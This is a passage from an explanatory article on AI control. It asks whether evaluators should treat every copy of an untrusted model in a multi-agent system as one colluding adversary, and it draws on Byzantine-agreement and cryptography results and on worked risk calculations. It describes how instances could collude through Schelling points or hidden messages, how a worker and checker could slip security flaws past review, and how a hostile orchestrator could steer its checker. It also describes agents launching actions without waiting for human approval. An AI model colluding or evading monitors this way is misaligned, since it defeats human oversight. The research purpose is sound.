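# Treating every copy of an untrusted AI model as one colluding adversary when testing multi-agent systems

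## What the assumption says and why evaluators make it

Developers often run several copies of one AI model on a single task. One copy divides the work, others carry it out, and another may review the result. To test whether such a system would stay safe with a hostile model inside it, evaluators have to decide which copies to treat as hostile and how well those copies work together. The most cautious choice, called the single-adversary assumption, is to treat all of them as one adversary with one plan. The assumption comes from AI control, a branch of AI safety research on how to use a model safely even if it is trying to do harm. Under other threat models (descriptions of who the attacker is and what the attacker can do), the adversary controls only some of the copies, and the same system can look much safer.

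### A coding system with three instances

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own context, which is the text available to it while it works. In a hierarchical agent system, one instance, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines what they return. Suppose a company asks such a system, made up of three instances of the same model, to add a password-reset page to its website. The orchestrator writes instructions for a subagent, the worker, which writes the code. A checker then reads the code, runs the tests, and either accepts the change or returns it with comments. Once the checker accepts the change, the orchestrator adds it to the website and reports to the company.

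Systems built this way are ordinary products. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it, according to the tool's documentation. The subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses, and counts pairing a generator with a verifier "among the most deployed" patterns. In the sample code of Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, the coding agent and the agent that verifies its work use the same version of Claude. Other companies also run several agents on one task, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives Grok 4 Heavy as an example.

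The worker and the checker have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) but different contexts. Much of the argument over the single-adversary assumption is about whether the shared weights or the different contexts matter more.

### What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards hold if the model tries to defeat them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* sets out the procedure. It addresses scheming, in which a model deliberately seeks power and hides that it is doing so. Developers first decide which of their models might be scheming, and call those untrusted. A red team, the people or programs that play the hostile model, then searches for strategies an untrusted model could use to cause an unacceptable outcome, and trains the model to carry them out. The evaluators estimate how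 likely that outcome would be if the model used those strategies. Developers count it as a success if the safeguards catch the model in the act.

A red team that plays the model assumes an attacker of limited skill. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes an early control experiment in which the red team built a program that wrote code with hidden backdoors, some of which got past every safeguard. The researchers measured how often the code got past and used that share as their estimate of risk. The red team may study the kind of input the model will meet and practise against the safeguards in advance, but it may not see the particular inputs used in the test. People have plenty of time to devise the plan, but the model has to carry it out during the test.

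Evaluators hardly notice that they are choosing which of the three instances in the coding system the red team plays, because they follow the usual rule. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* describes that rule as having the red team build a hostile substitute for every untrusted model, while developers treat trusted models as reliable tools. Trust is assigned to models rather than instances, so if the orchestrator, the worker and the checker are all instances of one untrusted model, the red team plays all three. The worker can then write a security flaw, the checker can approve it, and the orchestrator can leave it out of the report. If the red team played only the worker, the checker would really look for flaws in the code.

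### Three claims in one

The single-adversary assumption bundles together three claims:

1. Every instance of the untrusted model is hostile.
2. All the instances follow one plan.
3. Each instance knows what the others know, or can predict it well enough to play its part.

Redwood Research separately lists assumptions similar to these: the AIs consistently try to subvert safety measures, they can follow a strategy coordinated between all their instances, and they pick Schelling points perfectly. A Schelling point is a choice people converge on without talking, because each expects the others to expect it. Two hostile instances that cannot communicate openly need something like this to recognise each other or agree on when to act.

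Universal hostility is the easiest of the three to doubt. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* raises the possibility that a model behaves like a schemer only some of the time, or that it picks up harmful goals through poisoned training data or a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to drop its safety training. Poisoned training data would affect the weights and so could affect every instance, whereas a jailbreak hidden in a file that only the worker opens would affect only the worker. Researchers therefore distinguish coherent misalignment, in which a model acts as one consistently misaligned agent across most contexts, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain contexts.

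Even if every instance were misaligned, they might want different things. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that care mainly about scoring well in training and evaluation. An instance that wants reward for its own current task has no reason to care whether another instance succeeds, and would report a misbehaving copy if rewarded for it. In the coding system, such a checker would expose the worker if it expected credit for finding flaws, even though both were misaligned. The essay also warns that these instances could still work together once they became capable enough to benefit from it.

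Whether copies of a model share a goal depends partly on what the model treats as its "self". *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* compares models that seek reward only for the current training episode with models that seek it for a larger self, such as every copy with the same weights. The larger self would favour cooperation between instances. For near-future reward-seeking models, the essay gives 55% to the narrow kind and 45% to the broader kind. These are tentative guesses about one family of misaligned models, but they are close to an even split on whether all instances follow one plan.

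The remaining issue is knowledge, since a hostile worker may want to help a hostile checker but not know whether it faces one. Redwood Research points out that developers can stage so many fake opportunities that an apparent chance to team up with another instance is far more likely to be a test than real. It is "very unsure" how well AIs about as able as top human experts with an hour to think would cope. Picking a Schelling point doesn't look that hard, but there is no obvious reason training would teach it. An instance might also need only a very short secret message, which could be as simple as a password. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator can send one most easily because its job is to write instructions to the other instances.

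### Why evaluators accept it anyway

The most direct reason for the assumption is that copies share the same weights. If training has left a hostile goal in the weights, every instance has it, and an instance can guess what a copy will do from what it would do in the copy's place. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* adds that training text tends to refer to an AI in the singular, by its model name, and that developers then try to give the model one stable character. Both could lead a model to identify with all its copies. This reasoning works well for goals stored in the weights, but it is much weaker for goals that an instance picks up from its context.

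Evaluators also have trouble telling instances apart. Redwood Research argues that a model may be behaving well only to look aligned, so an evaluator has no test that would justify exempting the checker. Redwood compares this to companies serious about security, which assume that some employees are compromised because they cannot make sure that none are. The comparison is apt, but it supports a weaker assumption than a single adversary, since a company that plans for a few spies does not assume that its guard, auditor and engineers all work for the same foreign service. Evaluators need the argument from shared weights to justify treating every copy as part of one adversary.

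Evaluators also make the assumption out of caution. Safeguards that work against a perfectly coordinated adversary should also work against a clumsier one, a point proved in the older theory of distributed systems. Redwood Research draws a parallel with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, since developers may have considerable control over what their AIs find out.

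The assumption also makes testing simpler. Without it, a developer who wanted to argue that the copies can't coordinate would have to measure how well they coordinate. Redwood knows of no way to measure how well a model picks Schelling points without training that might drastically improve that skill. Testing whether a model can carry out a given plan is closer to an ordinary test of ability. A fixed rule also leaves developers less room to build a misleading case, or to accidentally pick the one weak experiment that looked reassuring. A regulator could also write such a rule down.

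Redwood acknowledges that evaluators who rely only on such tests will undervalue any safeguard that works because the assumption is false. The leading example is using one instance of an untrusted model to watch another, which is what the checker does. Redwood thinks this "probably works great" if the models cannot collude or are not inclined to. The assumption can also require the model to have implausible abilities. In one study, the researchers needed heavy numerical computation to find the model's best rate of attack, a problem no model could plausibly solve unaided. Redwood, which did the most to establish the conservative assumptions, would keep them for about half of control research, but it does not believe that situations in which all of them hold contain most of the risk.

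### How common the assumption is

Redwood names three of its own lines of work that make these assumptions, and a textbook by CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, presents it as a general feature of control evaluations that models may coordinate with other instances. The assumption is therefore the stated default in AI control. But control research has usually studied a single agent, according to *Multi-Agent AI Control* by Makins, Angelini and colleagues, which describes itself as the start of the empirical study of the multi-agent case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of research it wants to fund, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, still includes tests of whether control measures hold up against groups of agents. None of these sources counts evaluations, so any figure for how many tests of real hierarchies apply the assumption would be a guess.

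Security researchers who study groups of agents often start elsewhere, with an attacker who holds only part of the system.

### Partial compromise

A compromised instance is one that acts for the adversary, whatever the cause. The main alternatives to the single-adversary assumption differ in how many instances that covers and how they came to be so:

- Orchestrator only: the orchestrator acts for the adversary, while the subagents work honestly on whatever instructions it gives them.
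- One subagent only: a single worker or checker acts for the adversary, and every other instance behaves as intended.
- A fixed number: the adversary holds at most a set number of instances, and the safeguards must hold whichever ones they are.
- Independent compromise: each instance acts for the adversary with some probability *p*, regardless of the others, so that the worker and the checker both do so with probability *p*².
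- Common cause: one event or property compromises many instances at once.
- Spread: one instance turns first and then draws in others through messages, files or shared memory.

Most of these are already in use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests inserting one malfunctioning or adversarial agent as a stress test, and advises matching red-team exercises to the system's actual risks. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), a manager combines the answers of a group of agents. Under its instructions, the red team controls a specified number of those agents and may not alter the honest ones. *MAS-Shield* (2025) sets separate limits on how many workers and how many auditors can be compromised, with the limit for auditors at fewer than a third. It lets the compromised agents coordinate fully over time, so it drops the assumption that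 every agent is hostile but keeps the assumption that the hostile ones share a plan.

A common cause can make all the instances fail together without any plan. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes this from spread. Anderson imagines a feature of a shared environment, such as a hidden trigger in a company's code repository, that makes every agent that encounters it misbehave. Spread requires contact between agents, but it may start with just one of them. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that an ambitious goal could arise by chance in a single instance and reach the rest through shared context or persistent memory.

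The choice between these threat models affects which safeguards look worthwhile. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) treat a compromised agent and colluding agents as separate threats in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing multi-agent systems. They found that defences which worked well against one compromised agent gave no measurable protection against a colluding pair.

### From a conditional figure to a risk estimate

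A control evaluation answers a conditional question: if the model is hostile, how likely is an unacceptable outcome? A risk estimate also has to ask how likely the model is to be hostile. Leaving aside harm from honest mistakes, the relation is

P(harm) = P(hostile) × P(harm | hostile).

In a hypothetical case, if an evaluation estimates a 30% chance of disaster given a hostile model, and the developer sees a 2% chance that the model is hostile, the overall risk is 0.6%. Someone who read the 30% as the overall risk would overstate it by a factor of fifty. The conditional figure is also uncertain, and can be too low even under cautious assumptions, because the red team may miss the best attack. Redwood Research guessed that if an evaluation directly estimated less than a 1% chance of catastrophe given scheming, the real conditional risk would be perhaps 5% to 20%.

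Partial compromise complicates the word "hostile". Under the single-adversary assumption there are two possibilities, that no instance is compromised or that all are. Once the cases in between count as well, the overall risk becomes a sum over every set *S* of instances that might be compromised:

P(harm) = Σ P(*S*) × P(harm | *S*).

*Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* mentions a version of this for whole models, in which developers assign a probability to each set of models they might trust and average safety over the sets. If harm is most likely when every instance is compromised, a developer can still get a safe upper limit on the risk by multiplying the probability of harm in that case by the probability that at least one instance is compromised. Multiplying instead by the much smaller probability that all of them are scheming together would be a mistake, because it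 leaves out the malicious file that reaches only the worker. The result can then fall below the true risk, even if the evaluation was as pessimistic as possible.

Anthropic treats the two questions separately in one of its risk reports. The alignment assessment covers coherent and context-dependent misalignment and the opportunity for collusion, while a separate part covers monitoring and security. Anderson thinks developers are likely to make their mistakes on the first question. Evidence that current models lack coherent goals across contexts makes a coordinated scheme less likely, but it does little to rule out a shared trigger that makes many instances adversarial at once.

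## Adversary models from cryptography and distributed computing

Computer scientists had to decide whether to assume full or partial compromise long before anyone ran several copies of a language model on one task. In distributed computing and cryptography, researchers start a security proof by stating which participants the adversary may control and whether those participants can work together. They often set a maximum number of hostile participants and let them do anything.

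### A limit on the number of traitors

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how large that number can be when a group has to agree on something. A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while traitors may send anything to anyone and may collude. The generals stand for computers, and a traitor is a computer that malfunctions or that an attacker has taken over.

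Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

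Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report honestly, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same choice.

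In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* traitors, so seven for two traitors and ten for three. Lamport and colleagues proved this by going back to the case of three generals. If some procedure let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of *f* of them. A single traitor among the three would control only *f* parts, so the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

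This bound holds when senders have full control over the content of their messages. If the generals can sign their orders so that nobody can forge or alter them, a solution exists for any number of traitors. The lieutenants catch a commander who signs two different orders as soon as they compare them.

The coding system with an orchestrator, a worker and a checker has three members too. If the orchestrator describes the job to the checker one way and the worker reports different instructions, the checker cannot tell which of them is lying. A log of the original instructions that no instance can alter would serve the same purpose as a signature. The theorem covers only agreement, so a traitorous commander can still get every lieutenant to attack when they should all retreat. Similarly, no number of loyal instances guarantees that the checker will spot a security flaw in the worker's code,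 because the flaw is not a disagreement about orders. The threat model still applies to hierarchies of agents. It assumes that the adversary controls at most *f* participants, that they may be any *f*, and that they can coordinate perfectly.

### When many participants are really one

The bound applies only when a group has no more than *f* traitors, and it gives no reason to believe that this condition holds. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how badly that assumption can fail in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for each other. Such a network protects itself by giving the same job to several computers, which helps only if they really are different computers. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many and so receives several copies of the same job.

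Tests of computing power are a weak defence against one party posing as many. A network could require each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes up all the power of an ordinary computer, but a party with ten times that power could pass as ten newcomers. And unless the network tests everyone at the same moment, one party can pass as any number of newcomers by taking the tests one after another. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

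If a system can tolerate a fraction *φ* of hostile identities and each hostile party can present *g* identities, the system tolerates only a fraction *φ*/*g* of hostile parties. For example, if each attacker has ten identities, a network that can survive just under a third of its identities turning hostile is safe only while fewer than one party in thirty is hostile.

A developer who runs ten copies of one model knows that they all have the same weights, but must still decide whether to count them as ten participants or one. If the weights contain a hostile goal, the copies are one participant with ten identities, and a bound on the number of traitors gives no protection. Seven instances can tolerate two traitors and a hundred can tolerate 33, but a cause that compromises every instance will exceed the bound no matter how many instances the developer adds.

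Using several models helps, but reaching agreement despite one bad model takes at least four. If nine instances are split evenly between three models, one bad model supplies three traitors, and nine participants can tolerate only two. This is the argument about three generals again, because each model controls a third of the participants. With twelve instances split evenly between four models, a bad model still supplies three traitors, which is the most that twelve participants can tolerate. Three models are enough for a simple majority vote if nine checkers all see the same code and the honest ones all judge it correctly, because six honest votes beat three hostile ones.

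Evidence about ordinary errors suggests that copies of a model tend to fail together. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), classical results on combining several predictors assume that their errors are independent, but language-model agents often share training data and make correlated errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes joint failure among agents with the same base model as "no longer a conjecture", and cites work by Huang and colleagues in which agents from one model family had the same blind spots. Although shared blind spots don't imply shared hostility, a checker is likely to miss the same flaws as a worker built on the same model, even when both are honest. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from another family, and notes that developers usually use a different model but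 rarely go outside the family.

Cryptographers can also list the sets of participants an adversary may corrupt, which is more flexible than setting a maximum number. Dziembowski's *Multiparty Computations* describes protocols for an adversary who may corrupt any one set on such a list, called an adversary structure. This suits a hierarchy of agents well, because the list could include every instance of one model, the orchestrator alone, and each worker that reads files from outside the company, while leaving out combinations that no plausible cause would corrupt together. The developer still has to choose the list, and leaving out the wrong set is no better than guessing *f* too low.

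### How recent multi-agent systems set the bound

Designers of multi-agent systems have adopted these bounds, and in some cases their weakness. *MAS-Shield*, the defence that limits compromised auditors to fewer than a third, is an example. It picks three auditors at random to quickly check each output it examines. The output goes through if all three pass it, but if any of them objects, a larger panel decides by majority vote. The researchers tested the defence on groups of six workers, one of them malicious, and six auditors. Several kinds of attack lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 points, and the defence recovered 19.8 of those points.

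With six auditors, "fewer than a third" means at most one is compromised. Any three auditors picked at random include at least two honest ones, so a compromised auditor can never get a bad output through the quick check by itself. But the tests used one main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one smaller model for the quick checks. If the smaller model were compromised, all three quick checkers could pass a bad output and the panel would never see it. The limit of a third is reasonable for an attacker who has to take over auditors one at a time, but hard to justify for a fault in a model that several auditors share.

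Ruan and Zhang (2026) state this problem openly in *AgentCity*. They propose rules, written as programs on a public blockchain, for an economy of agents with different owners. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and the system compares their results. Agents must also put down a deposit to join, which makes a Sybil attack expensive.

Their threat model lists five kinds of adversary: a single compromised agent, a coalition of agents, an outside attacker, a dishonest human owner, and a compromised model provider. A compromised provider could build a hidden trigger into a model's weights and so compromise every agent that runs on it at once. If all the agents doing a task run on that model, the correlation between them approaches 1 and comparing their results detects much less. At a correlation of exactly 1, the comparison would detect nothing, since the agents would all return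 the same wrong answer. Requiring a deposit wouldn't prevent this either, because the agents' owners may have paid it in good faith.

As a remedy, Ruan and Zhang suggest using models from several providers. They also list honest providers among the assumptions behind their guarantees. Their planned experiment gives 15% of agents adversarial roles and adds a coordinated bloc of five voters halfway through, but it does not directly test a compromised provider. They add that their design has no defence left if most of the working agents turn hostile and the human overseers also fail.

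### One central adversary or several

In all of these models, the hostile participants can coordinate. Secure multiparty computation is the branch of cryptography in which several parties calculate a result without revealing their private inputs. Its traditional model also allows coordination, with a single adversary who controls every corrupt party and sees everything they see.

Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary version in which a trusted party collects the inputs, does the calculation and hands out the results. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more in it than in the imaginary version. Canetti and Vald (2012), in *Universally Composable Security with Local Adversaries*, point out that assuming a central adversary can make this test weaker, because the attacker in the imaginary version gains the same power to coordinate.

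In poker, two players who secretly tell each other their cards have a large and illegal advantage. If security is defined by comparison with an imaginary game run by a trusted dealer, and corrupt players can talk freely in that game, then a protocol that lets them talk freely counts as secure. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) rules this out by changing the imaginary game so that each player sits in a sealed cage and can communicate only with the dealer. Corrupt players may still agree on a strategy before the game and compare notes afterwards, but during the game a real protocol has to keep them as isolated as the cages would.

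The main obstacle is that players can send each other hidden messages. Any secure protocol needs randomness, and a player who can choose between several acceptable random messages can use that choice to pass information undetectably. Lepinski and colleagues avoided this by splitting the protocol into two stages. All the random choices happen before anyone sees a card, when the players have nothing useful to tell each other. Once play begins, each move corresponds to exactly one acceptable message, and the honest players stop the game if they see any other.

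They proved that this works for any finite game in which every move is public, as long as the players can pass each other sealed envelopes at the start. Without fully public moves, it can fail. For example, no collusion-free protocol for poker exists if the other players learn only how many cards someone replaces, and not which ones. The method also does not prevent signals outside the protocol, such as winks and coughs.

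Agents built on language models are far from meeting these conditions. They write to each other in ordinary language, which offers countless acceptable ways to say the same thing. Even players in the sealed cages can agree on a strategy beforehand, and copies of one model may not need to confer, because their shared weights could lead them to the same strategy. The worker and the checker could then act on a common plan even if a perfect barrier kept them from exchanging messages.

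Canetti and Vald split the adversary further. In their framework, each ordered pair of participants has its own local adversary, which knows only about communication between those two. Their example shows why one adversary per participant is not enough. Suppose A or B tells C something, and C passes it on to D without revealing who it came from. An adversary attached to C would see both conversations and could link them, even though C is honest. With a separate adversary for each line of communication, the definition can require that nobody be able to make that link.

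Applied to agents, this kind of adversary model describes a worker and a checker that are both hostile but each know only what is in their own context. The single-adversary assumption cannot describe this case, because it treats every instance as both hostile and aware of what the others know.

Some cryptographic systems are secure only if the participants do not collude. To hide a number from two servers, a client can pick a random number, send it to one server, and send the difference between the two numbers to the other. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so neither server learns anything alone, but together they can recover the hidden number with one addition. In 2011, Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova formally defined participants who are dishonest but do not collude, for computations that use an outside server. A client who relies on this assumption would normally look for servers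 run by separate organisations with reasons not to cooperate. Two instances of the same model, run by the same company, give the client no comparable reason to expect that they will not collude.

### Why full control is the worst case

The single-adversary assumption appeals to evaluators mainly because it covers every milder case. The proof takes only a few lines and also shows exactly what the evaluator has to keep fixed.

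Let *N* be the set of all instances of the untrusted model in a system, and let *S* be any smaller set of them that the adversary might control. A plan tells each compromised instance how to respond to whatever it sees. Instances outside *S* behave as their developers intended. Write W(*S*) for the expected harm under the most harmful plan available to an adversary who controls *S*. The claim is that

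W(*N*) ≥ W(*S*).

1. Take the most harmful plan for the instances in *S*. It causes harm W(*S*).
2. Now give the adversary control of all of *N*, and have it use the following plan. The instances in *S* do exactly what they did before, and every other instance does exactly what it would have done if it were honest.
3. Every instance now behaves just as it did in step 1. The safeguards receive the same inputs and respond in the same way, so the expected harm is again W(*S*).
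4. This is one of the plans open to an adversary who controls *N*. The most harmful of those plans must do at least as much harm, so W(*N*) is at least W(*S*).

Suppose a hostile worker in the coding system can get a security flaw past an honest checker 10% of the time. An adversary who controls all three instances can succeed at least that often, because it can let the checker review honestly and will do something else only if that works better.

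The same steps show that adding any instance to the compromised set never lowers the worst harm. They also cover hostile instances that don't coordinate or that have different goals, since a single plan can include instances that interfere with each other. The proof assumes that the adversary can reproduce honest behaviour, which is easy for a model that can do its assigned job. It also assumes that harm depends on what happens and not on which instances were compromised.

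Canetti and Vald's warning about central adversaries is consistent with the proof, which compares amounts of harm within one system. A cryptographic definition instead compares a real protocol with an imaginary one. A central adversary gains power in both, so the definition can allow more harm.

### Where the proof stops helping

W(*N*) is the harm done by the best possible plan, and a red team may not find that plan. Suppose the best plan under full control succeeds 40% of the time, but the red team's best attempt succeeds only 15% of the time. A single hostile worker with a good plan might succeed 25% of the time. The theorem still holds, since 40 is more than 25, but the evaluator's reported figure of 15% is too low even for the milder threat. This is a realistic worry because controlling more instances gives the red team more plans to search. A partial remedy that takes little extra work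 is for the red team to also test plans in which only the worker or only the orchestrator misbehaves, and report the highest success rate.

The proof does not cover a red team that follows one fixed colluding policy. It depends on the adversary's freedom to let some instances behave honestly, and a fixed instruction such as "the checker always approves the worker's code" removes that freedom. Collusion can also make an attack easier to detect. If the instances have to exchange messages to coordinate, a monitor may notice those messages, whereas a worker acting alone sends none. Researchers have measured a case in which collusion was not the most damaging policy. An evaluation with a scripted conspiracy therefore measures the harm from that conspiracy but does not set an upper limit on the harm from a single bad instance.

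The theorem also says nothing about which of two safeguards is better. Consider a choice between two reviewers for the worker's code, with invented figures for the worst harm in each case:

| Reviewer | Every instance of the untrusted model is compromised | Only the worker is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of the untrusted model | 40% | 4% |
| A weaker model that the developer trusts | 25% | 12% |

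Both rows are consistent with the theorem, because the figure is higher under full control in each. But the ranking changes between the columns. Under full control, the trusted model is the better reviewer because it stays honest when every instance of the untrusted model is compromised. If only the worker is compromised, the more capable reviewer is also honest and catches more. An evaluator who tested only full control would choose the trusted model and might never learn that the alternative was three times as safe against a single compromised worker. Choosing between them sensibly requires some estimate of how likely each kind of compromise is.

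### A group with no compromised members

So far, we have treated honest instances as harmless. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group can resist human control even though none of its members would do so alone.

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In a standard model of corrigibility, the agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether its action would do good, it has a reason to wait, because the human may know better. But the human also sometimes makes mistakes, which is a reason not to wait. The agent is corrigible if it judges waiting to be at least as good as either of the other two options.

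In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager oversees both. Both agents want the firm to make money. Each expects its own campaign to bring in 0.48 units of profit on average and the other campaign to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both figures. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the joint profit is a weighted average of what the two would earn alone.

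When the other agent has switched itself off, each agent prefers waiting (valued at 0.49) to launching immediately (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. When both are active, an agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign. An agent that expects the other campaign to lose money would rather launch its own to prevent this. If the second agent launches, the first expects to lose 0.10 by launching too and 0.18 by waiting. If the first launches, the second expects to gain 0.10 by launching and 0.03 by waiting. Both launching without asking is the only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random.

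The numbers in this example are close to a threshold. With this level of uncertainty and this manager, an agent on its own stops waiting once it expects a gain of more than 0.5. But the effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Agrawal and colleagues report finding it for many ways of combining the two payoffs, including sums with a bonus or penalty, maximums and minimums. They proved that it disappears when the joint payoff is exactly the sum of the separate ones, because the other agent's choice then doesn't affect whether waiting is worthwhile. A small departure from that sum is enough to bring it back. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects a gain of 0.4 from its own campaign will wait when alone and launch when the other does.

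The model is simple. Its two agents choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other, whereas an orchestrator acts first and gives instructions. Agrawal and colleagues say that hierarchy and communication could make the problem either better or worse. The example also requires the agents to disagree about the two campaigns, but copies of one model could easily do so if each had read only the brief for its own campaign.

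The result means that W(∅), the expected harm when no instance is compromised, may be more than zero. The figure for full control is still at least as large in principle, since an adversary controlling every instance could let them all behave normally. But a developer who estimates risk by multiplying that figure by the probability that at least one instance is compromised omits the harm that occurs when none is, and has to estimate that harm separately and add it.

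## How the choice changes the calculated safety of a hierarchy

The proof that full control is the worst case compares only amounts of harm, but a developer estimating risk also needs to know how likely each amount is. The coding system with an orchestrator, a worker and a checker is small enough to work through by hand. The probabilities used for it here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

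Suppose each of the three instances has a 1% chance of being compromised. A compromised orchestrator or worker tries to put a security flaw on the website, and harm occurs if the checker passes the flaw. An honest checker misses 10% of such flaws, while a compromised checker passes everything. The example assumes that honest instances cause no harm, so it leaves out the kind of group effect that Agrawal and colleagues found.

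### Separate causes and shared causes

If the three instances become compromised independently, the risk takes three steps to calculate:

1. The chance that the orchestrator, the worker or both are compromised is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.
2. The chance that the checker passes a flaw is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.9%.
3. The chance of harm is 0.0199 × 0.109, or about 0.22%.

About nine-tenths of this risk comes from cases where a single instance is hostile and an honest checker misses its flaw. Cases where the checker is also hostile contribute only 0.02%.

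Now suppose that the three instances are always compromised together. There is a 1% chance that this happens, and harm is then certain, so the risk of harm is 1%. That is more than four times the risk when they are compromised independently, although each instance is as likely to be compromised as before.

The assumption that copies fail independently suits causes such as a malicious file that only the worker opens, while the assumption that they fail together suits a hostile goal in their shared weights. A real system could face both kinds of cause. Engineers who design safety-critical equipment account for both with a beta factor, the fraction of each component's failures that comes from a cause shared by all of them. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a group of language-model agents in *More Agents, More Reliable?*

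If a tenth of each instance's 1% comes from a common cause, that cause strikes with probability 0.1% and compromises all three instances. When it doesn't strike, each instance still has a chance of (0.01 − 0.001)/0.999, or about 0.9%, of being compromised separately. The risk is then

0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.009)²] × [0.009 + 0.991 × 0.1] ≈ 0.0029,

or about 0.29%. The common cause supplies a tenth of each instance's risk but a third of the system's.

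The size of the shared part also determines how much a developer gains by improving the safeguards. The table compares the original design with one whose honest checker misses only 5% of flaws, and with one in which two checkers must both approve the code. Two honest checkers are assumed to miss flaws independently.

| How instances become compromised | One checker | One better checker | Two checkers |
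|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.22% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 0.29% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| All together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Adding a second checker cuts the risk ninefold if instances are compromised independently, but does not reduce it if they are always compromised together. In the middle row, a third or fourth checker would barely help, because adding checkers that run on the same model cannot reduce the risk below the 0.1% that comes from the common cause. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same kind of lower limit for majority votes. If each agent fails with probability *ε*, and all the agents share one outcome with probability *ρ*, adding voters cannot reduce the failure rate below *ρε*. This limit is also 0.1% when *ε* is 1% and *ρ* is 10%.

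This floor holds for a simple model in which a shared cause affects every agent or none. Two groups of agents can have the same pairwise correlation but different floors, because the floor for a vote depends on how often a majority fails at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the same simple model and acknowledges that dependence in real systems may be more complicated. A cause that affected the worker and the checker but not the orchestrator would need its own term in the model.

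### What a hostile orchestrator adds

A control evaluation of the coding system would report the chance of harm given which instances are hostile: 100% if all three are, 10% if only the worker or only the orchestrator is, and zero if only the checker is.

If each of the three instances independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. That is a safe upper limit, but it is roughly 14 times the true risk. Using the chance that all three are compromised, which is one in a million, would underestimate the true risk by a factor of about 2,000.

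The conditional figure of 10% for a hostile orchestrator holds only if the checker gets its instructions from somewhere else. In many hierarchies the orchestrator writes them, and a hostile one could use them to direct the checker away from the flaw. If an honest checker with such instructions misses half of all flaws, the conditional figure rises to 50%, and the overall risk under independence rises from 0.22% to 0.61%.

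If the instructions made the checker useless, the conditional figure would be 100%, the same as for full control. The overall risk under independence would be 1.1%, slightly more than the 1% for instances that all turn hostile together, because a hostile orchestrator would always succeed and a hostile worker would sometimes succeed by itself. Sending the company's original request straight to the checker would bring a hostile orchestrator's success rate back towards 10%.

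Instances can also fail together because they read the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approve an action if two of them agree. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Giving the reviewers different model labels lowered this only to 96.8%, but giving them separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.72%. The simulation was programmed to behave this way, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real agents. Still, a developer who buys a checker from another company and then lets the orchestrator brief it has removed only one link between the two, because the checker still relies on what the orchestrator tells it.

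### A hundred workers

The ranking reverses in a larger system with a different layout. Suppose 100 workers each handle a separate job with no checker, and any one of them can cause harm alone. Each still has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the workers are compromised independently, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they can only be compromised all together, the chance is 1%.

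On average one worker in the hundred is compromised in both cases. Independence spreads the compromises out, so most runs of the system contain at least one. Falling together concentrates them, so 99 runs in 100 contain none and the remaining run contains a hundred. Which is worse depends on how many hostile workers it takes to cause the harm:

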